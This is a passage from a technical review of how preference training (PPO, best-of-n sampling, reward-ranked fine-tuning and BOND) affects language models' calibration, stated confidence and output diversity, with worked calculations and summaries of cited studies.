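Here r̂ is the response's score without its stated confidence, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose Δ is 1. A response that scores 1.5 ends up with 2.0 if it states full confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. A response that scores 0.5 ends up with 0 if it states full confidence and 0.8 if it states 20%, so it does better with lower stated confidence.

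When the models gave bare answers, PPO-M and PPO-C gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six datasets, for both models. They had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

The repairs did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M raised Llama's AUC on three datasets and lowered it on the other three, again with bare answers. On TruthfulQA, the model favoured a confidence of 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. PPO-C's formula also has a flaw. The adjustment is linear in s, so the best confidence to state is 0 if the expected score is below average and 10 if it is above, even when the answer is 60% likely to be good.

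### Later measurements of stated confidence

Work from 2026 confirms the overconfidence but differs on how informative stated confidence is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking their actions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages, stated confidence was not a useful indicator of correctness for five of them. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence mainly indicated which model had answered. The second study used a single unusual task, so its results may not hold in general, and neither study compares models before and after preference training.

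*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also cites an account by Xie and colleagues (2026), in which supervised fine-tuning tends towards calibrated confidence, while methods such as PPO and DPO cause overconfidence by exploiting the reward. The Llama results fit the claim about PPO and DPO but not the one about supervised fine-tuning, because the supervised model's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was already about 93% when its accuracy was 72%.

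It is hard to check whether newer training recipes have fixed the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Does best-of-n inherit the bias?

Best-of-n uses the same scores as PPO, which suggests a simple argument:

1. The reward model scores confident wording higher, whether or not the answer is right.
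2. Best-of-n returns the sample with the highest score.
3. So best-of-n returns confident wording too often.

Suppose 30% of the reference model's samples sound certain and the reward model always ranks them first. With best-of-4, 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the replies then sound certain, and with best-of-16 the figure is 99.7%. If the reward does not depend on whether a reply is true, these replies are no more accurate than before.

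This extreme case overstates the problem in one respect, because best-of-n can only pick wording that the reference model already produces, and can make that wording at most n times as common. There may also be little room for confidence to rise. If best-of-n raised the supervised Llama model's stated confidence to 10 on every CommonsenseQA question without changing its accuracy, the ECE would rise from 0.208 to 0.282.

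The limit restricts how much more frequent a rare phrase can become, but it doesn't stop common phrases such as hedges from becoming much rarer. If 30% of samples hedge and the reward model always ranks them last, best-of-4 returns a hedge only when all four samples hedge, which happens 0.8% of the time. Since the OpenAssistant reward model penalised hedges much more than it rewarded certainty, losing hedges is probably the more realistic danger.

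The argument also assumes that correctness has no effect on the score. Suppose half of the samples are right, 30% sound certain, and the two are unrelated. What best-of-4 returns depends on how the reward model weighs correctness against tone:

| What the reward model ranks by | Replies that sound certain | Accuracy of certain replies | Accuracy of other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one random sample) | 30% | 50% | 50% |
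| Tone only | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| Tone first, then correctness | 76% | 63% | 94% |
| Correctness first, then tone | 53% | 91% | 97% |
| Correctness only | 30% | 94% | 94% |

A reward for correctness alone leaves the tone unchanged. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the same point about training, where such a reward has no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence because it doesn't depend on stated confidence. When correctness comes first and tone only breaks ties, replies worded as certain become more common, but they are right 91% of the time. Whether that wording is overconfident depends on what the reader takes "certain" to mean.

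In both mixed cases, the replies that sound certain are less accurate than the others, so a user who trusts them more would be misled. A wrong answer can win by sounding more certain than a right one, or because every sample is wrong, in which case the winner usually sounds certain. When tone comes first, a reply without certain wording wins only if none of the four samples sounds certain, so it is the best of all four on correctness. This result depends on certainty and correctness being unrelated at the start, which is too pessimistic for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Those models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they hedged.

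The worst case is a question that the reference model never gets right. All the samples are wrong, so correctness can't separate them and any preference for tone determines which one is selected. Even with a reward model that ranks correctness above tone, best-of-4 would return a confidently worded wrong answer 76% of the time, and best-of-16 would do so 99.7% of the time.

Both repairs for PPO could be adapted to best-of-n. A developer could select replies with the PPO-M reward model, or delete the confidence number before scoring, as PPO-C does. Deleting the number would stop it from affecting the choice, though hedges elsewhere in the reply would still affect it. Leng and colleagues tested their repairs only in training.

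Even a well-designed reward can't select expressions of doubt that the reference model never produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning struggles to reach confidence values that a model rarely samples, and extends the result to best-of-n sampling. It proposes supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of confidence values first. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the model's output distribution instead of sampling it. It finds that stated confidence values cluster at a few numbers for both right and wrong answers, even after training for calibration.

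### A best-of-n experiment with a bonus for confidence

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) present a theory of stated confidence under best-of-n and at least one experiment in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They consider an agent that states its confidence before acting and gets approval only if that confidence is above a threshold. If the true chance of success is 50% and the threshold is 70%, for example, every approved reply is overconfident. They prove that in such a case, if the reward model never ranks the less confident of two approved replies higher, best-of-n never reduces the average squared gap between stated confidence and the true chance. For n of 2 or more, it increases the gap unless all approved replies state the same confidence. If higher stated confidence always gets a higher score across all replies, the gap keeps growing with n until the agent always states the highest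 confidence the reference model ever gives.

The proof needs the assumption about ranking, which is stronger than a general tendency to favour confidence. Suppose the reference model occasionally writes a careful reply that states 70% confidence, and this reply gets the highest score. With a large n, best-of-n nearly always returns it, so the gap can fall below the reference model's even if the reward favours confidence on average.

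The researchers ran best-of-n in 540 configurations, confirmed all five of their hypotheses, and repeated the experiment on two further families of open models. However, they selected replies by a score that combined a penalty for miscalibration with a bonus for approval. The results show that selection alone can inflate stated confidence when the score favours it, but not how strongly an ordinary reward model favours it. No one seems to have measured stated confidence under best-of-n with a reward model trained on human comparisons yet.

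## Loss of entropy under each method

Stated confidence under best-of-n is largely unmeasured, but at least one study directly compares the variety of outputs under the two methods. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) applies PPO and best-of-16 to the same supervised fine-tuned model, with the same reward model. The results depend on which distribution one measures, because a model can lose nearly all of one kind of entropy and keep the others.

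### Tokens, responses, answers and prompts

Next-token entropy is the easiest kind to measure, since the network outputs the necessary probabilities at every position. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the next-token entropies along the way:

H(response | x) = Σ_t E[H(token t | x, earlier tokens)]

The average is over responses that the model itself produces, so a 200-token story with an average next-token entropy of 2 nats has a response entropy of 400 nats. That allows a vast number of different stories, but they may differ only in ways no reader would care about.

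OpenAI researchers accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's completion ended up describing a wedding party. The story usually led to the wedding plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. A comment on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* suggests that this model's next-token entropy may have looked ordinary, because a story can reach a wedding in so many ways.

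The comment offers no measurements, but the arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Response entropy splits into two parts:

H(response) = H(ending) + H(response | ending)

Suppose the stories used to have eight equally likely kinds of ending, and now they all end in a wedding. If the rest of the wording varies as much as before, response entropy falls by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, from 400 to about 398. Average next-token entropy falls from 2 to 1.99 nats, a change too small to notice on a plot.

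Answer entropy can also differ from average next-token entropy, even when the choice of answer is the only source of randomness. If a model starts with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability and then outputs a fixed 100-token explanation for that answer, its answer entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers, but its average next-token entropy is only 0.007 nats.

Another problem with the wedding model was that its endings no longer depended on the prompt. Researchers measure this by pooling one response to each of many prompts and checking how varied the pool is. The entropy of the pool is the average entropy on a single prompt plus the information that a response carries about its prompt. A trivia model that always gives the same correct answer to each question has zero entropy on every prompt, but its pooled answers are as varied as the questions. The wedding model's endings have zero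 entropy both on each prompt and across the pool.

The same comment proposed comparing samples by their embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A coauthor of the post had tried this with an OpenAI embedding model but gave up because similar completions often had embeddings that were far apart. Later studies of diversity have still used embeddings, usually alongside other measures.

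### Selection can raise entropy

People often assume that choosing the best of several samples must narrow the output distribution. In the two-answer example, it depends on whether the reward prefers the common answer or the rare one. These are the entropies in nats when the reward model always prefers the same answer:

| Reference probability of the preferred answer | One sample | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
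|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.644 | 0.479 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the preferred answer starts at a probability of 0.1, best-of-4 raises it to 0.344, which is closer to an even split, so the entropy nearly doubles. Entropy peaks at an n of 6 or 7, then falls as the preferred answer's probability approaches 1. When the preferred answer starts at 0.7, selection lowers entropy from the start. The reward-tilted optimum behaves similarly. Multiplying the odds by 52.5 raises the entropy of the first question from 0.325 to 0.416 nats.

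For long responses, it helps to rewrite the entropy of a distribution π in terms of the reference model:

H(π) = E_π[−log π_ref(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term measures how improbable the new responses are, on average, under the reference model. If the reward is unrelated to that probability, the first term stays equal to the reference model's entropy, and the total falls by exactly the KL divergence. Without ties, that is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and 1.84 for best-of-16, a negligible part of 400. If the reward favours text that is more probable under the reference model, the first term falls too and the loss is larger. In the two-answer example with a rare preferred answer, the first term rises from 0.325 to 0.861, so entropy increases despite a KL divergence of 0.217.

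The identity also shows that a KL penalty only loosely limits the loss of entropy. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* argues that the penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's because the KL divergence bounds the difference in entropy. It doesn't claim that this bound is tight. Suppose a policy always writes one predictable story, to which the reference model gives a probability of e⁻⁶⁰. Its KL divergence is only 60 nats, but it has lost all 400 nats of the reference model's entropy. Best-of-16 can't collapse like this because it makes no response more than 16 times as probable as it was under the reference model.

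### Entropy that a policy gradient loses by accident

Policy-gradient training can also reduce entropy when every response earns the same reward. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response y to a prompt x and changes the weights by the step size times the reward times ∇log π(y | x). In a simple example, a model has two answers, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1. Its only weights are the two logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities), which both start at 0, and the step size is 1.

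Suppose the first sample is A. The gradient is +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's, so after the step the logits differ by 1, and the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. A is now more likely to be sampled next, and if it is, its probability rises to 0.82. The reward model scores both answers equally, so B would be ahead if it had been sampled first.

When A has a probability of 0.73, it is drawn more often than B but gains less each time. Its log-odds rise by 0.54 if A is drawn and fall by 1.46 if B is drawn, so the expected change is zero, and the log-odds follow a random walk rather than snowballing. The steps get smaller as one answer comes to dominate, so the model tends to get stuck near an extreme. Once A reaches 99%, B is drawn about once in a hundred samples, and drawing it only lowers the probability of A to 93%. On average, the entropy falls from 0.693 nats to 0.582 after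 one step and 0.520 after two.

The usual remedy is a baseline, such as PPO's critic. If the critic correctly predicts a reward of 1, neither answer does better than expected and the weights don't move. GRPO gets the same result by comparing each response with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. But a critic's predictions are never exact, and a baseline only removes noise from the updates without changing their average. When there is also a wrong answer, the average update still favours the more common of the two right answers, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

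A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the even split. After the first step, a penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts 0.04 from the reward for A and adds 0.06 to the reward for B. This lowers the log-odds of A by an average of 0.04 at the next step, whereas the first step raised them by 1. The penalty would therefore restore the even split only slowly, while each new sample can move the model away from it again.

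Clipping in PPO also affects entropy. With a typical clipping range of 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears at 1.2 times its old value, so one update can raise a token from 1% to about 1.2%, or from 80% to 96%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the upper and lower limits separately on maths problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it. The paper contrasts this with training on random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. True rewards reduce entropy by themselves, which the paper attributes to the suppression of incorrect reasoning. Part of the entropy loss in an ordinary run therefore comes from the reward and part from the algorithm's settings.

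### The covariance account

Recent work on reasoning models has produced a formula for the combined effect. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues consider a model that stores a separate logit for each action, where an action is typically a token. One policy-gradient step with step size η changes its entropy by approximately

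ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

where A(a) is the advantage of action a and the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. As *LightReasoner* (2025) explains, entropy falls when the likely actions tend to have positive advantages, and it can rise when the unlikely ones do.

The two-answer example fits this. Let the preferred answer have reward 1 and the other reward 0. If the preferred answer has probability 0.7, the formula gives an entropy loss of 0.075η nats. If its probability is 0.1, entropy rises by 0.036η nats. Best-of-4 also lowered entropy in the first case and raised it in the second. So the formula doesn't separate the entropy loss that the reward requires from any further loss caused by the optimiser.

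Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with REINFORCE, GRPO and PRIME, all without a KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. Performance R and entropy H followed the curve R = −a · e^H + b, with constants a and b fitted to the data. Since H can't go below zero, performance on this curve peaks at b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

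*UloRL* (2025) tested a similar idea, attributing the fall in entropy to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. With ordinary training, entropy gradually fell in all three models tested. When the researchers left those tokens out of the updates, entropy rose. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed only which tokens were used in the updates.

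Other attempts to preserve entropy have had mixed results. Raising the sampling temperature is common, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that this only delays the collapse. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, their approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

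*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared these methods with several others and found no stable ranking. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters, while KL-Cov had the best at 7 billion. At the larger size, Clip-Cov's score on a maths benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71% on the same benchmark, so total entropy is evidently a poor guide to answer quality.

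Most of this work uses rewards from an automatic check of the final answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a reward model trained on human comparisons, though the direction seems to. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy declined continuously during RLHF and stayed noticeably higher on creative writing and role-play than on maths, coding and logic.

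### PPO and best-of-16 on the same summaries

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is valuable because, unlike the others discussed here, it has a best-of-n arm. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then ran PPO on the supervised model with β = 0.05.

The researchers measured diversity in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second is one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of the summaries. The third uses a natural language inference model to classify pairs of sentences, and the score is higher when there are more contradictions and fewer implications. To measure diversity on a single prompt, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, scored each set, and averaged the scores. To measure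 diversity across prompts, they took one summary per post and scored all the summaries together.

On the first two measures, PPO's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's for a single prompt, but only slightly less varied across prompts. Best-of-16's summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's across prompts on those measures, or more so. The third measure showed no meaningful difference for a single prompt or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model can't fully explain PPO's loss of diversity across prompts, since best-of-16 used the same reward model without that loss. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16's summaries beat the human-written reference more often than PPO's did, and PPO's did so more often than the supervised model's, so best-of-16 had not kept its diversity by selecting too weakly to matter.

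The large loss of diversity was on single prompts, but the researchers reported single-prompt diversity only for the supervised and PPO models. The experiment therefore lacks the most informative comparison, and we don't know how much of that loss best-of-16 would share. Measuring it would have required 16 best-of-16 summaries for each of 500 posts, each chosen from 16 samples, or 128,000 samples in all.

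Kirk and colleagues also sampled at different temperatures. They drew the best-of-16 candidates at 0.7, because that gave better summaries, but measured the diversity of the other models at 1. A temperature of 0.7 narrows the distribution before any selection. With two answers of probability 0.7 and 0.3, it lowers the entropy from 0.611 to 0.539 nats. If anything, this makes the result across prompts more favourable to best-of-n, which kept its diversity despite the lower temperature. But any single-prompt comparison at these settings would have mixed the effect of temperature with that of selection.

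A second set of experiments, with models from Meta's OPT family, weakens the conclusion about diversity across prompts. There the researchers used best-of-64. These are the scores for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Supervised | PPO | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, one prompt | 0.79 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Embeddings, one prompt | 0.45 | 0.06 | not reported |
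| Inference, one prompt | 0.06 | −1.54 | not reported |
| Distinct word sequences, across prompts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Inference, across prompts | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Across prompts, best-of-64 is the least varied of the three here, and PPO has lost no diversity. Best-of-64 scored slightly below the supervised model at all five model sizes and on all three measures. PPO did lose diversity across prompts in the smaller models, most of all in the smallest, where its embedding score was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for the supervised model and 0.72 for best-of-64. PPO's collapse on single prompts is the more robust finding. It gave almost the same summary every time for a given post, while its summaries of different posts varied as much as the supervised model's.

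The collapse may also be specific to short outputs. Kirk and colleagues ran initial tests on instruction-following models and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect their measures don't work well on long responses, and PPO models tend to write longer ones.

### A stronger penalty and less diversity

Kirk and colleagues also trained PPO models with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting that a stronger penalty might increase diversity but reduce quality. Instead, the higher penalties reduced the diversity of summaries generated from the same prompt and generally reduced their quality too.

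This result is hard to reconcile with the reward-tilted optimum, which approaches the supervised model as β grows. As β rises from 0.05 to 1.0, the factor by which a 1-point difference in reward multiplies the odds falls from e²⁰ to e. A run that reached the optimum at β = 1.0 should therefore have kept most of the supervised model's diversity. The result suggests that PPO stopped well short of the optimum, and that at least some of its loss of diversity came from the training process rather than the reward. The researchers don't explain the result. One possible reason is that they chose the step size with β at 0.05, and it may not have suited a penalty 20 times as strong.

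Changing the reward can preserve some diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares ordinary PPO with a variant whose reward encourages diverse outputs. On Reddit summaries, the variant's diversity was 16.7% higher than ordinary PPO's for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 6.2% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. The experiment does not show how much of ordinary PPO's diversity loss would also have occurred under ordinary best-of-n selection.

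### Which training stage narrows the outputs

The supervised model that Kirk and colleagues used as their starting point may already have lost some of the pre-trained model's diversity. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models in a controlled set-up and measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of complete outputs after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two kinds of diversity differently, so the loss of one kind can't be inferred from the loss of the other. Two studies can therefore attribute the loss of diversity to different stages without contradicting each other, if one measures tokens and the other measures outputs.

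In a later paper, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras report that O'Mahony and colleagues trace the collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage. For reasoning tasks, Dang, Baek and colleagues' *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) attributes it to supervised fine-tuning. As supervised fine-tuning went on, the model's first attempt was right more often, but the chance of at least one right answer among many attempts fell rapidly. The model's probability had converged on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore the lost variety.

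Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that the training data matter as much as the training stage. They compared two versions of the same three-stage recipe on the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The "Think" version was trained on reasoning written by two teacher models. The "Instruct" version started from the Think model after its first stage and was then trained on a broader mix of sources. The table gives the change in embedding diversity on single prompts at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity.

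| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

On average, the policy gradient affected diversity the least in both versions, though in Instruct's answers to grade-school maths problems it still removed diversity equal to 37% of the pre-trained model's. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning straight after pre-training. These kept 93% of the original diversity on average, but got only 50% to 61% of the maths problems right, compared with 93% for Think. The reinforcement learning in all of these models used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, which makes it different from PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Still, the results show that a policy gradient doesn't have to cause the kind of collapse that Kirk and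 colleagues found.

The Olmo models also provide a real counterpart to the wedding stories. On a creative-writing task, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its wording became more varied but its stories became more similar, so measuring only the wording would have shown a large gain in diversity.

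Some of the loss of diversity is just the removal of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of coding problems, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. The loss is most harmful when the model settles on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the model's single most probable response, for every model tested, because the samples converged on the misconception that the question was about.

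No later study seems to have measured diversity under both PPO and best-of-n. The results for the separate stages still matter for best-of-n because it samples from the supervised model. After supervised fine-tuning on maths, the 16 candidates may all contain the same solution, and selecting among them with the reward model then makes almost no difference. The Think model gained only 0.4 points on grade-school maths from a majority vote over 16 samples, while the pre-trained model gained 24.

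## Models fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs

To avoid generating sixteen samples for every reply, developers often run best-of-16 once over a fixed set of prompts, fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, and give users single samples from the new model. Like PPO, and unlike best-of-n sampling, this changes the weights. But it minimises the same loss as pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and uses the reward only to select the training responses. If PPO harms calibration because it abandons that loss, fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs might avoid that harm.

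### RAFT and expert iteration

The simplest version is RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a round of it in three steps:

1. The software samples n responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. It scores them and keeps only those with the highest reward.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to maximise the log-probability of the responses that remain.

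A developer can stop after one round or repeat the process by sampling from the fine-tuned model. Xiong and colleagues trace the repeated version to a 2017 paper by Anthony, Tian and Barber on expert iteration. In that method, a tree search guided by a neural network finds better moves in a game than the network would choose alone. The network is trained to imitate the search, then guides a stronger one. RAFT uses best-of-n in place of the search. STaR, a closely related method, generates one solution per problem, gives the model the answer when a problem is difficult, and retrains the original pre-trained model in each round instead of the latest one.

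Suppose every training example is the best of n draws from the reference model. The average loss of a model π on these examples is

−Σ π^(n)(y) · log π(y) = KL(π^(n) ‖ π) + H(π^(n))

The entropy term doesn't depend on π, so fine-tuning on the winners minimises the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the model. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model matches the best-of-n distribution, so the earlier calculations also apply to it.

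Unlike a best-of-n system, the fine-tuned model has next-token probabilities that describe its own replies. In the tomato example, it would assign 88% to "Yes" and would begin with "Yes" 88% of the time. But the guarantee that best-of-n gave for unscored exam questions no longer holds, because the model's weights have changed.

RAFT is also closer to a policy gradient than it looks. Suppose accepted responses have a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, and the developer takes only one small step on each batch of fresh samples. The average step is then proportional to

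Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

which is exactly REINFORCE without a baseline. The two methods separate when the developer takes many steps on the same batch, because the model then approaches the distribution of the accepted responses instead of moving slightly towards it.

### Why log loss favours calibrated answers

Near the start, a yes/no example showed that the loss −log p is lowest when the probability of a single word matches its frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this to answers that a model can word in many ways. Suppose that on some set of questions a model has 70% confidence in its top answer, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every response that gives the top answer by e^τ, and rescale. The average loss changes by

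ln(0.3 + 0.7 · e^τ) − 0.6 · τ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative τ reduces the loss. The minimum is at τ = −0.44, where confidence is 60% and the loss is 0.023 nats lower than at τ = 0. In general the slope equals confidence minus accuracy, so changing τ can reduce the loss unless the two are equal.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole texts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probability of every text whose probability is above a threshold by a factor s. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the model's total probability for those texts minus their actual share of the training distribution. If the two differ, some rescaling would reduce the loss. They note that equality between the two is a weaker property than a low ECE, since it involves only one threshold. A model can also satisfy it without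 any knowledge by giving every text the same probability.

Nakkiran and colleagues formalize this idea using adjustments that choose τ, between −1 and 1, from the model's confidence alone. For example, an adjustment might set τ to −0.44 whenever confidence is 70% and leave everything else unchanged. A model is locally loss-optimal if none of these adjustments would reduce its expected loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in the sense defined earlier for answers, if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. They also prove a more general version, in which near-calibration and near-optimality go together.

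The theorem is fully proved, but it doesn't show that training produces a locally loss-optimal model. To show that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps, each of which they have only partly proved.

One assumption is that pre-training leaves no easy improvements unused. This seems reasonable, since developers train until the loss on new data stops falling. A theorem also supports it in a simpler setting. If small networks can represent the adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks gives a network that the adjustments can't improve much. But developers don't train language models this way.

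The other step concerns which adjustments are easy. To say "Paris" less often, in any wording, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs to estimate at every position how likely it is to end up with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted next-token probabilities from these estimates. The calculation resembles the W(ua)/W(u) correction for best-of-n. The proof shows that a network can represent the adjustment, but not that training will produce it.

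The whole argument, which infers a model's calibration from its ability to predict its own answers, is therefore a conjecture, though the experiments with LoRA adapters described earlier support it. The argument applies only to training with log loss, including supervised fine-tuning. It gives no reason to expect calibration after PPO or DPO, though it doesn't rule calibration out.

### Calibrated to the responses that survive

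In this theory, an answer counts as right if it agrees with the response in the data. Pre-training data are texts that people wrote, which are mostly correct on many factual questions. After best-of-n selection, the data are the highest-scoring responses from each set of n samples. A model that has learned these responses well is calibrated to how often an answer appears among them, which can differ from how often the answer is true.

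With the plausibility reward from earlier and a reference model calibrated at 70% confidence, the more common answer makes up 99.2% of the training data after best-of-4. A model trained on this data has the lowest possible loss when its confidence in that answer is 99.2%. A developer who tests that model on new best-of-4 winners will find it perfectly calibrated, even though it is right on only 70% of the questions.

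Some of the problem can remain even if the reward tracks the truth. Suppose software checks the answers to maths problems, and the developer trains on every correct response among four samples. On 70 of every 100 questions, the common answer is right and appears in an average of 2.8 of the four samples, which gives 196 correct samples in total. On the other 30, the rarer answer is right and appears in an average of 1.2, which gives 36. The common answer therefore makes up 196/232 ≈ 84.5% of the training data.

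The reference model gave the common answer a probability of 70% on both kinds of question, so suppose the fine-tuned model can't tell them apart either. Training with log loss then leads it to give that answer a probability of 84.5% on new questions of this sort, although the answer is right only 70% of the time. The model becomes overconfident even though every training example was correct, because easy questions contribute more examples than hard ones.

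How the developer builds the dataset determines the size of this error:

| Training data from a perfect checker | Confidence on new questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct response among four | 84.5% | 70% |
| One correct response per question, dropping questions with none | 75.3% | 70% |
| One correct response for every question, sampling until one appears | 70% | 70% |

So a reward that tracks the truth is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training to preserve calibration. In the first row, training has the same effect as squaring the reference probabilities and rescaling them, so a temperature of 2 would restore 70%.

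Experiments with self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, have found overconfidence that recalibration can largely remove. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) follows a model through five rounds. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, and the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones only from 0.711 to 0.704. But with a temperature fitted before the first round, average confidence after the last round was 4.9 points above accuracy. The raw ECE hardly reflected this, because average confidence started at 96.3% and had little room to rise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that overconfidence grew from round to round under three common self-improvement methods, and that recalibrating the model afterwards removed much of the error.

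### What a second round does

Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n to a best-of-n distribution is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original. Suppose the reward always prefers an answer that the reference model gives 30% of the time. Best-of-4 raises its probability to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.760. If the model learns this distribution exactly and the developer applies best-of-4 again, the probability becomes 1 − 0.240⁴ = 0.997, the same as for best-of-16 from the reference model.

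| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Answer that starts at 0.30 | Answer that starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.760 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.997 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.000 | 0.726 |

Three rounds of best-of-4 fine-tuning need 12 samples per prompt, whereas best-of-64 needs 64. Needing fewer samples makes the method attractive, but repeating it removes the protection that a small n gives against false answers with high rewards, so a rare mistake can become the model's usual answer after three rounds.

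Measuring entropy after only one round can also lead a developer to conclude that the procedure is harmless. With two possible answers, the entropy in the 30% case falls only slightly in the first round, from 0.611 to 0.551 nats, but then falls to 0.022 in the second.

### BOND

Sessa and colleagues developed BOND, short for best-of-n distillation, to train a model directly towards the best-of-n distribution. It minimises a mixture of two KL divergences:

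(1 − w) · KL(π^(n) ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π^(n))

Fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs minimises the forward divergence, KL(π^(n) ‖ π), which is large when the model rarely gives responses that best-of-n often returns. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π^(n)), is large when the model often gives responses that best-of-n rarely returns.

Suppose a model leaves out responses that account for half of the best-of-n distribution's probability and doubles the probability of the rest. Its backward divergence is only 0.69 nats, but its forward divergence is infinite. Now suppose a model follows the best-of-n distribution half the time and otherwise gives a bad response that best-of-n returns once in a million times. Its forward divergence is about 0.69 nats and its backward divergence about 6.2. A model trained on the forward divergence alone can therefore still give some bad responses, and one trained on the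 backward divergence alone can lose variety.

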